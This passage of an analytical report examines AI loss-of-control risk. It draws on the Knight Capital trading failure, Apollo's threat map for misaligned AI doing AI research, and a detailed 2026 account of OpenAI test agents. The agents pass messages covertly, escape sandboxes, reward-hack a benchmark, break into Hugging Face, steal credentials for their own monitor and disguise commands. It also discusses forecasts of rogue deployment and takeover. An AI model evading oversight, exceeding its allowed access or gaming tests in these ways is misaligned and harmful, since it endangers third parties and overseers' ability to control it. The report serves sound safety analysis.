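A similar sequence has happened without any AI. On 1 August 2012 the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a faulty software release. The faulty program was a router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to trading venues. The US market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), described the events in a settlement order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

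According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the fault began in 2003, when Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code in the router. In 2005 Knight moved the code that had counted completed trades and told Power Peg when to stop, and did not retest the function. In July 2012 Knight prepared new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme, reusing a flag (a software switch) that had once turned Power Peg on. A technician copying the new code to the router's eight servers missed one. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring such a check.

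When orders with that flag reached the eighth server, they activated Power Peg, which kept sending new orders because its count no longer worked. In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, almost 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with a net $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and a net short position of $3.15 billion in 74 others, having sold shares it did not own. Its eventual loss averaged about $10 million for each minute of trading.

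Knight had warnings before the market opened, because from about 8:01 that morning an internal system sent staff 97 emails that referred to the router and contained the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. When the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account but could not quickly tell where it came from. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to any automatic control, and the monitoring screen did not display it.

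Knight's response made the problem worse. The company had no procedure for halting the router and no guidance for staff in a serious incident, so its technologists looked for the cause while the router kept trading. They wrongly suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working correctly. The change took effect immediately and, the SEC found, caused further orders to activate the old Power Peg code on those servers as well.

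Elsewhere in the business, one of Knight's trading groups already had a suitable safeguard, which automatically shut down certain strategies when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits. Knight also released the new code in stages, starting on 27 July, but the stock exchange programme began only on 1 August, so the staging probably had little chance of revealing the fault.

Knight's case is good evidence for the later steps of the invented scenario. An unread warning, a limit connected to nothing and a mistaken repair can turn a technician's slip into a very large loss, even with simple software and experienced staff. The case offers no evidence about AI reviewers, because Knight had no second reviewer, human or AI. The router also could not adapt, so the fault could not return in a new form once people understood it. On the scale of Stix and colleagues, a $460 million loss scores about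 59, just below the threshold of 62, so it would count as a Deviation if an AI system had caused it. The loss was still large enough to cause Knight problems with its required capital.

### The same update from a misaligned author

In the second version of the scenario, the author agent's work includes preparing training for the next operations agent. The author agent has an aim that its developers did not intend, and the new operations agent acquires it. As before, the approver is overloaded, the screen is green and the director is absent.

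This is a small example of a route to loss of control that Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) sets out for AI companies. The companies use AI systems to automate the research that produces more capable ones. If a system doing that work is misaligned and passes its misalignment on to its successors, the developers may lose control of those successors, which may then do the research for the next generation. *AI Behind Closed Doors* described the route a year earlier, and the threat map breaks it down into separate pathways.

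Apollo assumes three conditions:

1. **The company uses the AI system for AI research and development.** The system automates part of that work or all of it.
2. **The system is highly capable.** It can carry out the particular actions on the map, although Apollo does not assume that it does so perfectly or without anyone noticing.
3. **The system is misaligned and has a propensity to scheme.** In other words, it covertly pursues goals of its own.

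Developers' statements support the first condition. Apollo Research cites their public accounts of using AI extensively in research and engineering, and their leaders' stated intention to automate individual researchers by 2028. The second condition is a matter of degree, and Apollo expects to revise it as systems complete longer tasks.

The argument depends most on the third condition. Apollo reasons that a scheming system would hide its intentions, so a developer could plausibly use one without knowing it. This explains how a company could miss such a system, but it is not evidence that any company has one. The map also gives no probability that the three conditions hold together.

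A misaligned agent would also undermine the earlier arithmetic, which treats flaws as accidents scattered among 146,000 changes. An agent that pursues its own aim may not produce flaws at random, so a check's average miss rate matters less than how well it catches the changes that serve that aim. Each of the agent's changes might also look sound when reviewed on its own.

Most of the precautions remain useful, but they need more from the organisation:

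| Precaution | Against a pure malfunction | What it also needs against misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Holding area for deleted files | Makes the damage reversible | Protection for training data and earlier versions of the agent, as well as files |
| Tests by someone other than the author | Expose a mistaken assumption | People who write the tests and keep control of them |
| Independent reviewers | Catch what the author overlooked | Reviewers that do not have the author's aim |
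| Staged release | Reveals the fault on a small scale | Evidence that the agent behaves the same way after the trial |
| Alarm on unexpected results | Prompts an investigation | Figures from a source that the agent does not supply |
| A named person who can stop the agent | Ends the harm | Authority over the author agent and any successors too |

The most obvious way to repair a bad update is to return to an earlier version. Last week's operations agent is safe to use if the author agent made an honest mistake. But if the author agent is misaligned, last week's version may have the same aim, and the company might ask the author agent itself to write the correction.

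One counterargument is that a misaligned aim must survive every new round of training, and each round gives the developers another chance to remove it. If those chances were independent, the aim would become less likely to survive with every version. But independence is as doubtful here as it was for the reviewers, because a developer that relies on the same tests for every version may miss the same aim every time.

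### Setting limits before the agent starts work

The company might have avoided both versions by deciding more carefully what the agent could access. Stix and colleagues propose a way to do this without first determining how capable or misaligned a system is. Researchers have not agreed on which capabilities would lead to a loss of control, or at what level, so they focus instead on the deployment context, affordances and permissions, which people can set from outside the system.

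A system's deployment context is its use and the setting in which it is used. Stix and colleagues compare two systems in the same army, one that transcribes archive documents and one that helps to select targets. They call only the second context high-stakes, because a malfunction there would have severe effects, and complexity or a lack of time could let the malfunction spread from one system to the next. They also count AI research and development as high-stakes, along with critical infrastructure and military uses.

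A system's affordances and permissions further limit what it can do in its context. For each affordance, Stix and colleagues advise asking whether the task needs it and which other actions it makes possible. They single out permission to run any code on a machine, because with it the system can act without its overseer knowing. They also recommend planning for future systems that might persuade poorly informed users to grant them more access.

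For the invented company, the framework points to the decision in March. The agent worked on every internal system, including payroll, so a mistake could spread even though clearing out old files sounds like a minor task. The agent needed to find unused files and perhaps move them, but not to delete them permanently, and certainly not on every system.

In the misalignment version, preparing the next agent's training would also count as a separate, higher-stakes use under the framework. An author agent that only corrects the deletion rule does not need access to training data.

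The framework works better for systems that change occasionally than for those that change constantly. Stix and colleagues want companies to repeat the assessment at set intervals and whenever the risk changes. The operations agent receives an update every 3.6 minutes on average, and nobody can fully assess it at that pace. The company would need a rule to identify the few updates that widen the agent's access, and a person would have to assess those.

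Commercial pressure is a harder problem, which Stix and colleagues acknowledge. Restricting a system makes it less useful, and they expect companies to relax the limits as systems improve. In the scenario, the manager relaxed a limit because confirming deletions took too long.

Stix and colleagues describe a "state of vulnerability", in which a system has, or could obtain, enough capability and access to cause a severe loss of control once misalignment or a pure malfunction triggers it. Since nobody can rule out both triggers, they conclude that every deployment in such a state risks this outcome.

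That conclusion follows, but the argument doesn't establish how likely such a failure is. The invented company takes 146,000 such chances a year, and depending on how its checks overlap, it releases a serious flaw either every seven years or every 25 days. A company should worry about both rates, but they call for very different responses. Losing its payroll records would also be much less severe than the national or global disasters that Stix and colleagues have in mind.

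### Accidents as failures of control

Apollo's map covers only routes in which an AI system carries out the actions without people taking part. Examining the roles of the company's approver and its absent director requires another kind of analysis, which the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP) provides. STAMP is the theory behind the control loop and the four-step hazard analysis, called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), that Barrett and colleagues apply to AI.

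Older methods of hazard analysis work best when an accident comes from a broken part. STAMP starts from the limits a system must stay within to be safe, called safety constraints, and treats an accident as a failure of the controls that should keep the system within them. An accident can therefore happen without any part breaking. Barrett and colleagues point out that each AI system might operate exactly as its developers trained it and still contribute to a hazard. In the malfunction version, the operations agent applies its new rule exactly, the reviewers run the tests correctly and the approver follows her instructions.

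One safety constraint for the company might be that the operations agent must never delete the only copy of data that a program still needs. The analyst then draws the control loops that are supposed to enforce it. In the first loop, the reviewer agents control the author agent and use test results as feedback, but the author agent wrote the tests. In the second, the approver controls the release, and her feedback is a summary from the reviewer agents. In the third, the engineers control the running agent. They monitor it on a screen and can stop it, but the stop command also disables services they rely on. The drawing shows that the first two loops have no independent source of information, which is easy to miss in a list of the three checks.

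The next step is to ask how each command could be unsafe, as with the bookkeeper's pause button. For example, the approver might hold back an urgent repair, or release an update before the trial in one department has finished. Barrett and colleagues expect errors of timing and duration to be especially hard to handle. Controllers who cannot react as fast as an AI system have to predict what it will do, and may get it wrong. Knight's removal of the new code was unsafe in a different way, because giving that command at all created a hazard.

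*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) also applies STPA to AI and offers a more general constraint, that safeguards and oversight must match or exceed the deployed model's actual capabilities and autonomy "at all times". This is hard for a company whose agents keep changing, because a safeguard that was adequate in March may be too weak by June, and a yearly review would not reveal it. Barrett and colleagues recommend regular audits and procedures that check whether each change to a system has weakened its controls.

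They also draw a lesson for investigations from Leveson's work. Accidents often result from several weaknesses at once, and correcting only the triggering event leaves the rest in place. The SEC (2013) made a similar criticism of Knight when it announced a $12 million penalty. It found that the firm had reacted too narrowly to earlier incidents and had not adequately considered their root causes. Knight's review of its controls had largely consisted of listing the existing ones and confirming that they worked. The invented company would make the same mistake if it restored the old definition of "unused" and changed nothing else.

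The evidence that STPA works for AI is still limited. Barrett and colleagues cite Mylius (2025), which analysed an AI coding agent in research and development and found that STPA can identify causes that less structured approaches may miss. They do not claim that STPA finds every hazard, and they did not compare their framework with alternatives.

Their own analysis covers the simple case of a human controller in charge of a process that contains AI. They leave for later work any system with several interacting AI agents, controllers that are part human and part AI, or AI that modifies its own training. The invented company has the first two features in both versions and something close to the third in the misalignment version. An analyst could still draw the company's control loops, but could not rely on the existing table of AI-related causes to cover them.

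Barrett and colleagues also consider systems that no set of controls could keep safe. They argue that analysing such a system can still be worthwhile, because it may show the designers that they should not build it. A milder finding for the invented company might be that its staff can oversee 40 changes a day but not 400.

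## What happened inside OpenAI between May and July 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had an experience similar to the invented company's. AI agents on its internal systems did things nobody had asked them to do, several employees saw part of it, and the work continued. The agents later broke into Hugging Face's servers, and then further into OpenAI's own network. Most of the evidence comes from two OpenAI documents dated 26 August, a technical report and a shorter account titled *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Outside investigators examined part of the record, and Hugging Face had published its own account before anybody knew who the attacker was.

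### May and June: agents leave each other messages

In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) drew up a chronology from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. The chronology starts on 7 May, when the company began training an experimental model. The agents in training worked in sandboxes, many without internet access, but they shared one internal service that supplied software packages.

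On 8 May OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible task, which depended on online documents the agent could not open. While the agent kept trying, it left a file in the shared service. Four days later a second agent, which also lacked a file it needed, left a note there asking other agents for it. More agents found such notes and added their own, until they were using the service as a message board.

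OpenAI had meant these agents to work separately. But it also trains its models to work in teams using a dedicated tool, and it believes the habit carried over to tasks without the tool.

By 26 May some agents had used the service to reach the internet, which their tasks did not allow. Around the same time, an internal team noticed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. OpenAI's accounts do not cover what the team did next, but nearly six weeks later the leaders in charge of incident response still did not know about the board or its significance.

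According to Willison's chronology, OpenAI began training another experimental model on 11 June, this one designed to be highly persistent. It could reach the shared service and read the messages that earlier agents had left. It appears to have later done most of the damage at Hugging Face. OpenAI kept the model for internal research, and only a few employees used it.

### 27 June to 7 July: an alert, an outage and a restart

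On 26 June agents gained administrator rights over the shared service while taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can break into software. The next day a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on its research network. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders traced the activity to the test and recognised that agents were using the service as a message board and a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

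In hindsight, this was probably the best chance to prevent the break-in, which happened two weeks later. Agents taking ExploitGym are supposed to attack software, so signs of an attack may have looked like the test working normally, which makes the advice easier to understand. But the agents were attacking a service they depended on instead of their assigned targets, and that should have stood out.

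According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), two employees had warned executives months earlier, and the executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible for OpenAI to release its models on time. It is unclear whether that pressure affected the decision of 27 June.

The agents carried on for another week, until they overloaded the service and it failed late on 4 July. When staff investigated on 5 July, they found that agents had taken administrator control. Staff took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and closed the route the agents had used to gain control. A rebuilt version was running about five and a half hours after responders opened the incident. The rebuild happened to erase the message board. OpenAI told the software's maker about the flaw on 6 July and restarted its cybersecurity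 tests on 7 July.

The repair was a quick and competent fix for a faulty program, but it did not address the agents' behaviour. Agents had spent weeks looking for ways around their restrictions, and closing one route gave them no reason to stop. Wiping the messages also could not remove habits that the persistent model had picked up in training. The SEC criticised Knight Capital for a similarly narrow reaction to its earlier incidents. The OpenAI leaders who handled the repair lacked the information that would have shown it was too narrow, although some of their colleagues had held part of that information since May.

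### 8 to 13 July: the break-in at Hugging Face

Agents were back on the internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, within about a day of the restart. By that evening they had a new message board.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main board between 8 and 13 July. These agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched never joined the board. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part. The persistent model powered about 95% of the attacking agents, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public, powered most or all of the rest.

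The agents divided the work. One sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Others volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tests, because the results would help the group. The agents also argued and interfered with each other's work.

On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed on the public internet and shared them on the board. Over the next three days agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained company credentials and a limited amount of internal data. In less than 13 hours, they went from having access to one server to having high-level access across several groups of servers.

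Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, including all those the investigators identified as leading the attack. The investigators suspect that an outside process ended the runs, but they do not know what it was. The attack was therefore already fading when Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July, and it is hard to say how much further it would otherwise have gone.

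Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion without OpenAI's help. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, credits a detection system that uses a language model to sort real security signals from noise. Staff then used AI to work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The commercial models they tried first blocked material that looked like an attack, so they ran an openly available model on their own machines. They concluded that autonomous agents had carried out the intrusion, but could not tell which model was behind them. On 17 July OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data.

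### 19 to 21 July: OpenAI finds its own agents

By then agents had turned back to OpenAI's network. A monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began to stop the tests about five and a half hours later, at 17:37. Much of the most serious intrusion into OpenAI's own systems happened during those hours. Agents gained administrator control of a research cluster (a group of linked computers). Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that they also read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool.

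On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them while responding to an intrusion into its own systems. From this, OpenAI learned that its own test was probably the attacker Hugging Face had described. OpenAI disclosed this publicly on 21 July.

The full shutdown took longer. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July, and by 23 July staff reported that all work with the persistent model's family had ended. On 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. On 29 July, ten days after the alert, it shut down one more version that it had since found.

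OpenAI's explanation changed over the following weeks. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally and that the models had been after the test's solutions. It did not mention what staff had seen in May or the alert of 27 June, which the company described in August. In the technical report, OpenAI then conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the shorter account, published the same day, it wrote "should have". The shorter account also calls the incident a "warning shot" that loss-of-control incidents are possible with today's models, but does not quite say that this was one.

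### What the agents were after

The agents were trying to pass a test called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent is given a piece of software with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a secret code. Some tasks are impossible because the flaw cannot be used to get the code. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% are impossible, and OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%). Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task came up, on average, about 47 times as often as a solved one.

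Within hours of setting up the main board, the agents had found a shortcut that gave them the right code for any task, but they did not trust it. Some had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended flaw. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked, and less for the solutions that OpenAI's first statement had emphasised. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check, so the agents could have passed with the codes they already had, and the attack did not improve their scores.

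This was reward hacking, so misalignment better describes the immediate cause. But malfunction also contributed, because missing files and broken tasks made it impossible for the agents to succeed honestly. Training had made the problem worse. OpenAI found cases where agents had been rewarded for using methods it had not intended, and such behaviour became more common during a training run that contributed to the persistent model.

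Some of the agents' written reasoning shows that they knew the attack was outside their task. A few refused to take part. One hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. It treated the go-ahead as authorisation, although no person had authorised anything.

OpenAI had also reduced its safeguards for the test. It switched off the filters that block dangerous cybersecurity work because it wanted to measure the models' full capabilities. The agents ran without the standing instructions and automatic reviews that OpenAI uses in its products. In later experiments, the company found that its product's usual instructions and surrounding software can reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during the test by a factor of more than 100.

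The company's monitors for the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, did not cover these tests either. This is harder to justify than removing the filters, because filters can stop a model from showing its full ability, while a monitor that only alerts staff need not lower its score. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be optimistic, because OpenAI had by then used hindsight to make its monitors better at recognising this behaviour. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and nobody acted on the alert on 27 June.

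### The outside investigation

OpenAI invited METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. Two investigators from METR and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit, but invited them back after they raised questions about the data. Their collection of transcripts, each recording the actions and reasoning of one agent, grew from about 285 to about 1,300. They also had the contents of the main message board and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

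The investigation covered only 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. It did not cover the earlier events in training, the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July or the quality of the company's response. It is good evidence of how many agents took part and what they were trying to do, but it does not independently confirm what OpenAI's staff knew on 27 June or why the tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI is still the main source on both points.

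The second weakness is that the investigators relied heavily on AI. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, so nobody could have read them all in six days. The investigators delegated much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. One of these agents overlooked a large amount of data, and another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled them, though they noticed no case of it. To test how complete their material was, they took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that wrote them. The result suggested that their transcripts came from agents responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. The overall numbers are therefore probably sound, but the accounts of what particular agents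 thought and did deserve more caution.

On concealment, the investigators found that some agents tried to disguise how they had worked, apparently to fool the automated scorer and not people.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published text. The investigators say that, apart from redactions they marked, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit that their wish not to discourage companies from allowing such investigations influenced some of their drafting and editing choices, but they stand by their findings.

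*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team around the start of October. Two had worked on the company's own investigation, and one of those two, Tomek Korbak, had been METR's technical contact. OpenAI accused the three of mishandling sensitive information. Korbak said the company had told him, though not in writing, that he was dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or to the incident, and it has not published its specific reasons, so outsiders cannot easily judge between the two accounts. Even so, employees may now be more cautious about what they tell an outside investigator.

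### A long-running model that OpenAI paused

On 20 July, the day it linked its agents to the break-in, OpenAI published an account of a separate case that it had handled better. The case involved the model that in May had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, an old problem in geometry. The model could work alone for very long periods, and a limited group of staff were using it under monitoring.

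In one case the model had instructions to post its results only in the company's internal chat, but the public benchmark it was working on had instructions to post them on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and spent an hour getting around the restrictions on external access. OpenAI soon closed the post, but other participants had already seen the idea, and several later record-breaking entries credited it. In another case the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security check blocked it, the model worked around the check and told the user it was doing so.

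OpenAI concluded that approving actions one at a time was not enough, because every step could look acceptable while the full sequence did something nobody would have approved. It paused access to the model, built new tests from the failures, and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it until the user has reviewed it.

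OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low severity. One missed action was a command to end every process the model was allowed to end on a machine, which did no damage because it timed out. Another company might have rated that more serious. OpenAI restored limited access, and by 20 July it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

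OpenAI returned one persistent model to use under new checks at roughly the same time as its on-call staff allowed tests of another to continue. Part of the difference may be that employees were using the first model for their own work and could see what it did for them. The second was running as thousands of copies in a test, and the company's monitoring of agents' reasoning covered most internal coding work but not this model.

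### Where oversight failed and where it held

| Part of oversight | Where it failed | Where it held |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | OpenAI did not notice the break-in of 11–13 July; nobody was monitoring the agents' reasoning during the tests | A team saw the messages in late May; alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July drew attention to the agents' activity |
| Understanding | The leaders responding on 5 July did not know about the message board, although other staff had seen it | Responders traced the June alert to the right test within the day; on 20 July they made the connection with Hugging Face |
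| Deciding | On-call staff let the test continue on 27 June; OpenAI restarted testing on 7 July; responders took over five hours to begin stopping it on 19 July | Staff took the service offline on 5 July; the company paused the long-running model |
| Taking effect | The July repair did not keep the agents off the internet; one version of the persistent model remained to be shut down on 29 July | Responders were able to end the tests and block new ones |

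By the end of June, OpenAI had most of the facts it needed to understand what was happening, but they were spread among people who did not put them together. The company's tools for stopping a test seem to have worked once somebody decided to use them. However, the agents had no known aim of preventing a shutdown, so the incident did not test whether OpenAI could have stopped agents that tried to prevent one. By the time responders acted on 19 July, the agents had credentials for the tool that had raised the alarm.

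## The case for treating such an event as a near-term threat

OpenAI did stop its agents in the end, and the damage was limited. People who see loss of control as a near-term threat worry mainly about later agents, which will be more capable and will probably have more access. Stix and colleagues made the argument in 2025, before any of this had happened. In outline, it runs:

1. AI systems are rapidly becoming more capable.
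2. Companies and governments give these systems more and more access, because it pays.
3. Alignment is imperfect, so some systems will pursue things that nobody intended.
4. Even an aligned system can malfunction, and nobody can rule that out in advance.
5. A serious loss of control therefore becomes likely, unless something interrupts the chain.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. According to NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026), he said that the systems are improving very quickly, that nobody yet knows how to control them safely, and that the companies may not learn how in time if they keep racing.

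### Which premises are already true

AI progress has been fast enough to surprise people who study it closely. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who later helped investigate the OpenAI incident, made predictions about AI capabilities, and by early March she reported that they were already starting to come true (Cognitive Revolution, *It's Crunch Time*, 2026). Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien judge in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026) that Anthropic's Mythos had the hacking ability of a nation state in March. The argument also depends on this progress continuing, which is a projection, though Stix and colleagues assume only that existing trends hold.

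Companies already let internal AI systems read private code and start training runs. Stix and colleagues expect this access to widen as economic and strategic incentives draw AI into work that is now too complex or costly for it, including some in defence and sensitive parts of government. But companies can put safety ahead of these incentives, at least for a while. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after the summer's incidents, though slower training does not reduce the access that existing models have.

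Strong evidence shows that alignment is imperfect today. OpenAI's agents attacked another company to pass a test. Ajeya Cotra told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that training had made the agents very persistent, even at tasks that looked impossible (*Ajeya Cotra*, 2026). Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote that no lab has a robust solution to such problems, according to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* (2026).

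People who see such an event as a near-term threat expect alignment to still be imperfect when systems are much more capable. This is a projection, and they base it on the absence of a plan. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "we do not yet have a plan" for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as Newton (2026) reports in *The AI safety vibe shift*. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who recently joined OpenAI's board, thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control such a system. According to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, the hope is that AI systems will find the solution themselves while they are improving rapidly. Developers would then be relying on systems whose alignment they had not yet established.

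The premise about faults needs little new support, since Knight Capital's router went out of control without having any aims. The conclusion is less well supported, because every incident on record is a Deviation on the scale of Stix and colleagues, and people still have to infer that a serious loss of control could happen.

### When one trigger is enough

Stix and colleagues describe a *state of vulnerability*, in which AI systems have so much capability and access that only a trigger is needed for a loss of control. They apply the idea to whole societies as well as to single deployments. A country would be in this state if its water, electricity and hospital supplies all ran on AI and hardly anybody could still do the work by hand. Even if the systems ran perfectly for years, the country would remain vulnerable throughout, because people could not take over if a trigger occurred.

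Stix and colleagues think society is likely to reach this state unless governments and companies deliberately manage the incentives. Once it does, they think it is highly likely to face a loss-of-control threat at some point. They don't give a numerical probability for either claim.

They also doubt that better alignment would remove the danger, because pure malfunctions could still occur. In the imagined country, a fully aligned system could flood a district because a technician had swapped the labels on two valves. Testers cannot try every combination of conditions, so they will miss some faults of this kind.

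This seems right, but it probably understates how much alignment would help. An aligned system would normally report the flood and obey an order to close the valve. A pure malfunction is therefore easier to stop than a system pursuing a misaligned aim, unless the malfunction causes harm very quickly or also disables the means of stopping it. If researchers solved alignment, the remaining losses of control would mostly be accidents that people could contain.

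Since neither trigger will go away, Stix and colleagues want society to hold the state of vulnerability in "perennial suspension", so that it never turns into an event. The measures include rules on which deployments are acceptable, emergency plans that are easy to put into action, rigorous tests before deployment, limits on what a system can affect, and monitoring by both people and AI. Perennial suspension is demanding because these measures have to work every year.

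### From "possible" to "likely eventually"

The argument moves from a danger that exists in any given year to one that is likely in the long run. A short calculation tests that step. If the chance of a serious loss of control is *p* in each year, the chance of at least one in *n* years is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Chance in each year | Over 3 years | Over 10 years | Over 50 years | Years until the total passes 50% |
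|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 5% | 693 |
| 1% | 3% | 10% | 39% | 69 |
| 5% | 14% | 40% | 92% | 14 |
| 10% | 27% | 65% | 99% | 7 |

The arithmetic is sound, because any fixed chance above zero approaches certainty over enough time. But "eventually" might mean seven years or seven centuries. Someone could accept every premise, put *p* at 0.1%, and reasonably treat the threat as remote. Calling it near-term requires a reason to think *p* is already high or soon will be.

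The calculation assumes that the annual risk stays constant. If it started at 10% and halved every year as precautions improved, the cumulative risk would never reach 19%. Perennial suspension would have to reduce the risk in a similar way, because holding it at a low level only postpones the event.

The yearly risk could also rise. Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at 10% within one year and near 50% within three if AI companies fail to take proactive steps, according to EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026). A constant 10% a year would give 27% over three years. Reaching 50% would require a risk of about 25% in each of the second and third years. Part of that increase may come from the condition attached to the three-year forecast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, likewise summarises the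 50% as the chance of disaster if companies press ahead as fast as they can.

The other assumption is that the years are independent, so a safe year is no evidence about the next. But the risk in every year depends on facts that nobody knows yet, such as how hard alignment is. Suppose the yearly risk is equally likely to be 2% or zero. The average is still 1%, but the chance over 50 years is 32% instead of the 39% in the table, and it can never exceed 50%, however long the period. Each quiet year is some evidence that the risk is zero. Near misses also link the years, because a company that has had one may take more care afterwards.

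### Four readings of the summer of 2026

Marius Hobbhahn, Peter Wildeford and Nate Soares gave their views within days of OpenAI's first statement, when OpenAI had not yet disclosed what its staff had seen in May and June. Cotra wrote at the end of August, after working on the outside investigation, so she had much better information.

Hobbhahn, the founder and chief executive of Apollo Research, asked what people should expect from much more powerful models if nobody can contain one at this level. He called the incident a wake-up call about both loss of control and the security of AI companies (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*). His question is fair, but OpenAI had connected its sandboxes to a shared service and switched off some safeguards, so the escape is better evidence about that setup than about the best containment a company could build.

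Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, a non-profit that campaigns for the United States to prepare for human-level AI, told Booth that companies should strengthen containment but also prepare for a world where "even best practices aren't really good enough". An OpenAI employee, speaking anonymously, said that the company tries to patch every escape but cannot anticipate everything a creative AI might do, and that related incidents had been happening inside the company for some time.

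Soares, co-author of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, drew the most sweeping conclusion from the incident. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026), he took it as a warning "to not make them smarter", which he thought would probably require global collaboration. His conclusion depends on a view about superhuman AI he already held, and a break-in by agents trying to pass a test can support only part of it.

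Cotra's estimate is the most widely quoted and the easiest to misread. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), she wrote that, compared with the reward hacks known six months earlier, the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. The figure describes how far, in her judgement, agents' behaviour had moved from ordinary cheating towards takeover, not how likely agents are to go the rest of the way. In the wording Platformer quoted a few days later, the path to a full takeover involves taking over the AI company first.

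Cotra made a separate forecast about the next six months, to roughly the end of February 2027. She thought that by then the most advanced agents would likely be capable of setting up a rogue deployment, meaning that they would keep running covertly inside the company without its permission. They might not want to, but she thought that one more jump of the same size in the agents' numbers, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could give them the motive.

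From there, she found it plausible that events could escalate into a takeover. The agents could recruit newer, more capable models, make sure those models served the group's interests, and weaken the company's monitoring. The new models could then strengthen the group further. This resembles the automated-research route on Apollo's threat map, except that it starts with many cooperating agents. Even if they succeeded, the agents would control only a company, so a full takeover would also require governments and armies to depend on the same systems.

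An estimate like Cotra's of how far away such an event is assumes that the remaining steps are much like those already taken, but they may be harder. In July the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, and had no known aim of continuing to operate after the test. A rogue deployment would have to deceive people who were looking for it, and keep doing so for months. However, about 7% of the transcripts that Cotra and her colleagues examined contained disguised commands, and the same techniques could mislead a human reader.

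### A contained accident or a takeover

People who agree that the threat is near can still expect very different events. In a contained accident, a company or a public service loses control of a system, suffers real damage and regains control. In a takeover, AI systems gain power that people cannot take back.

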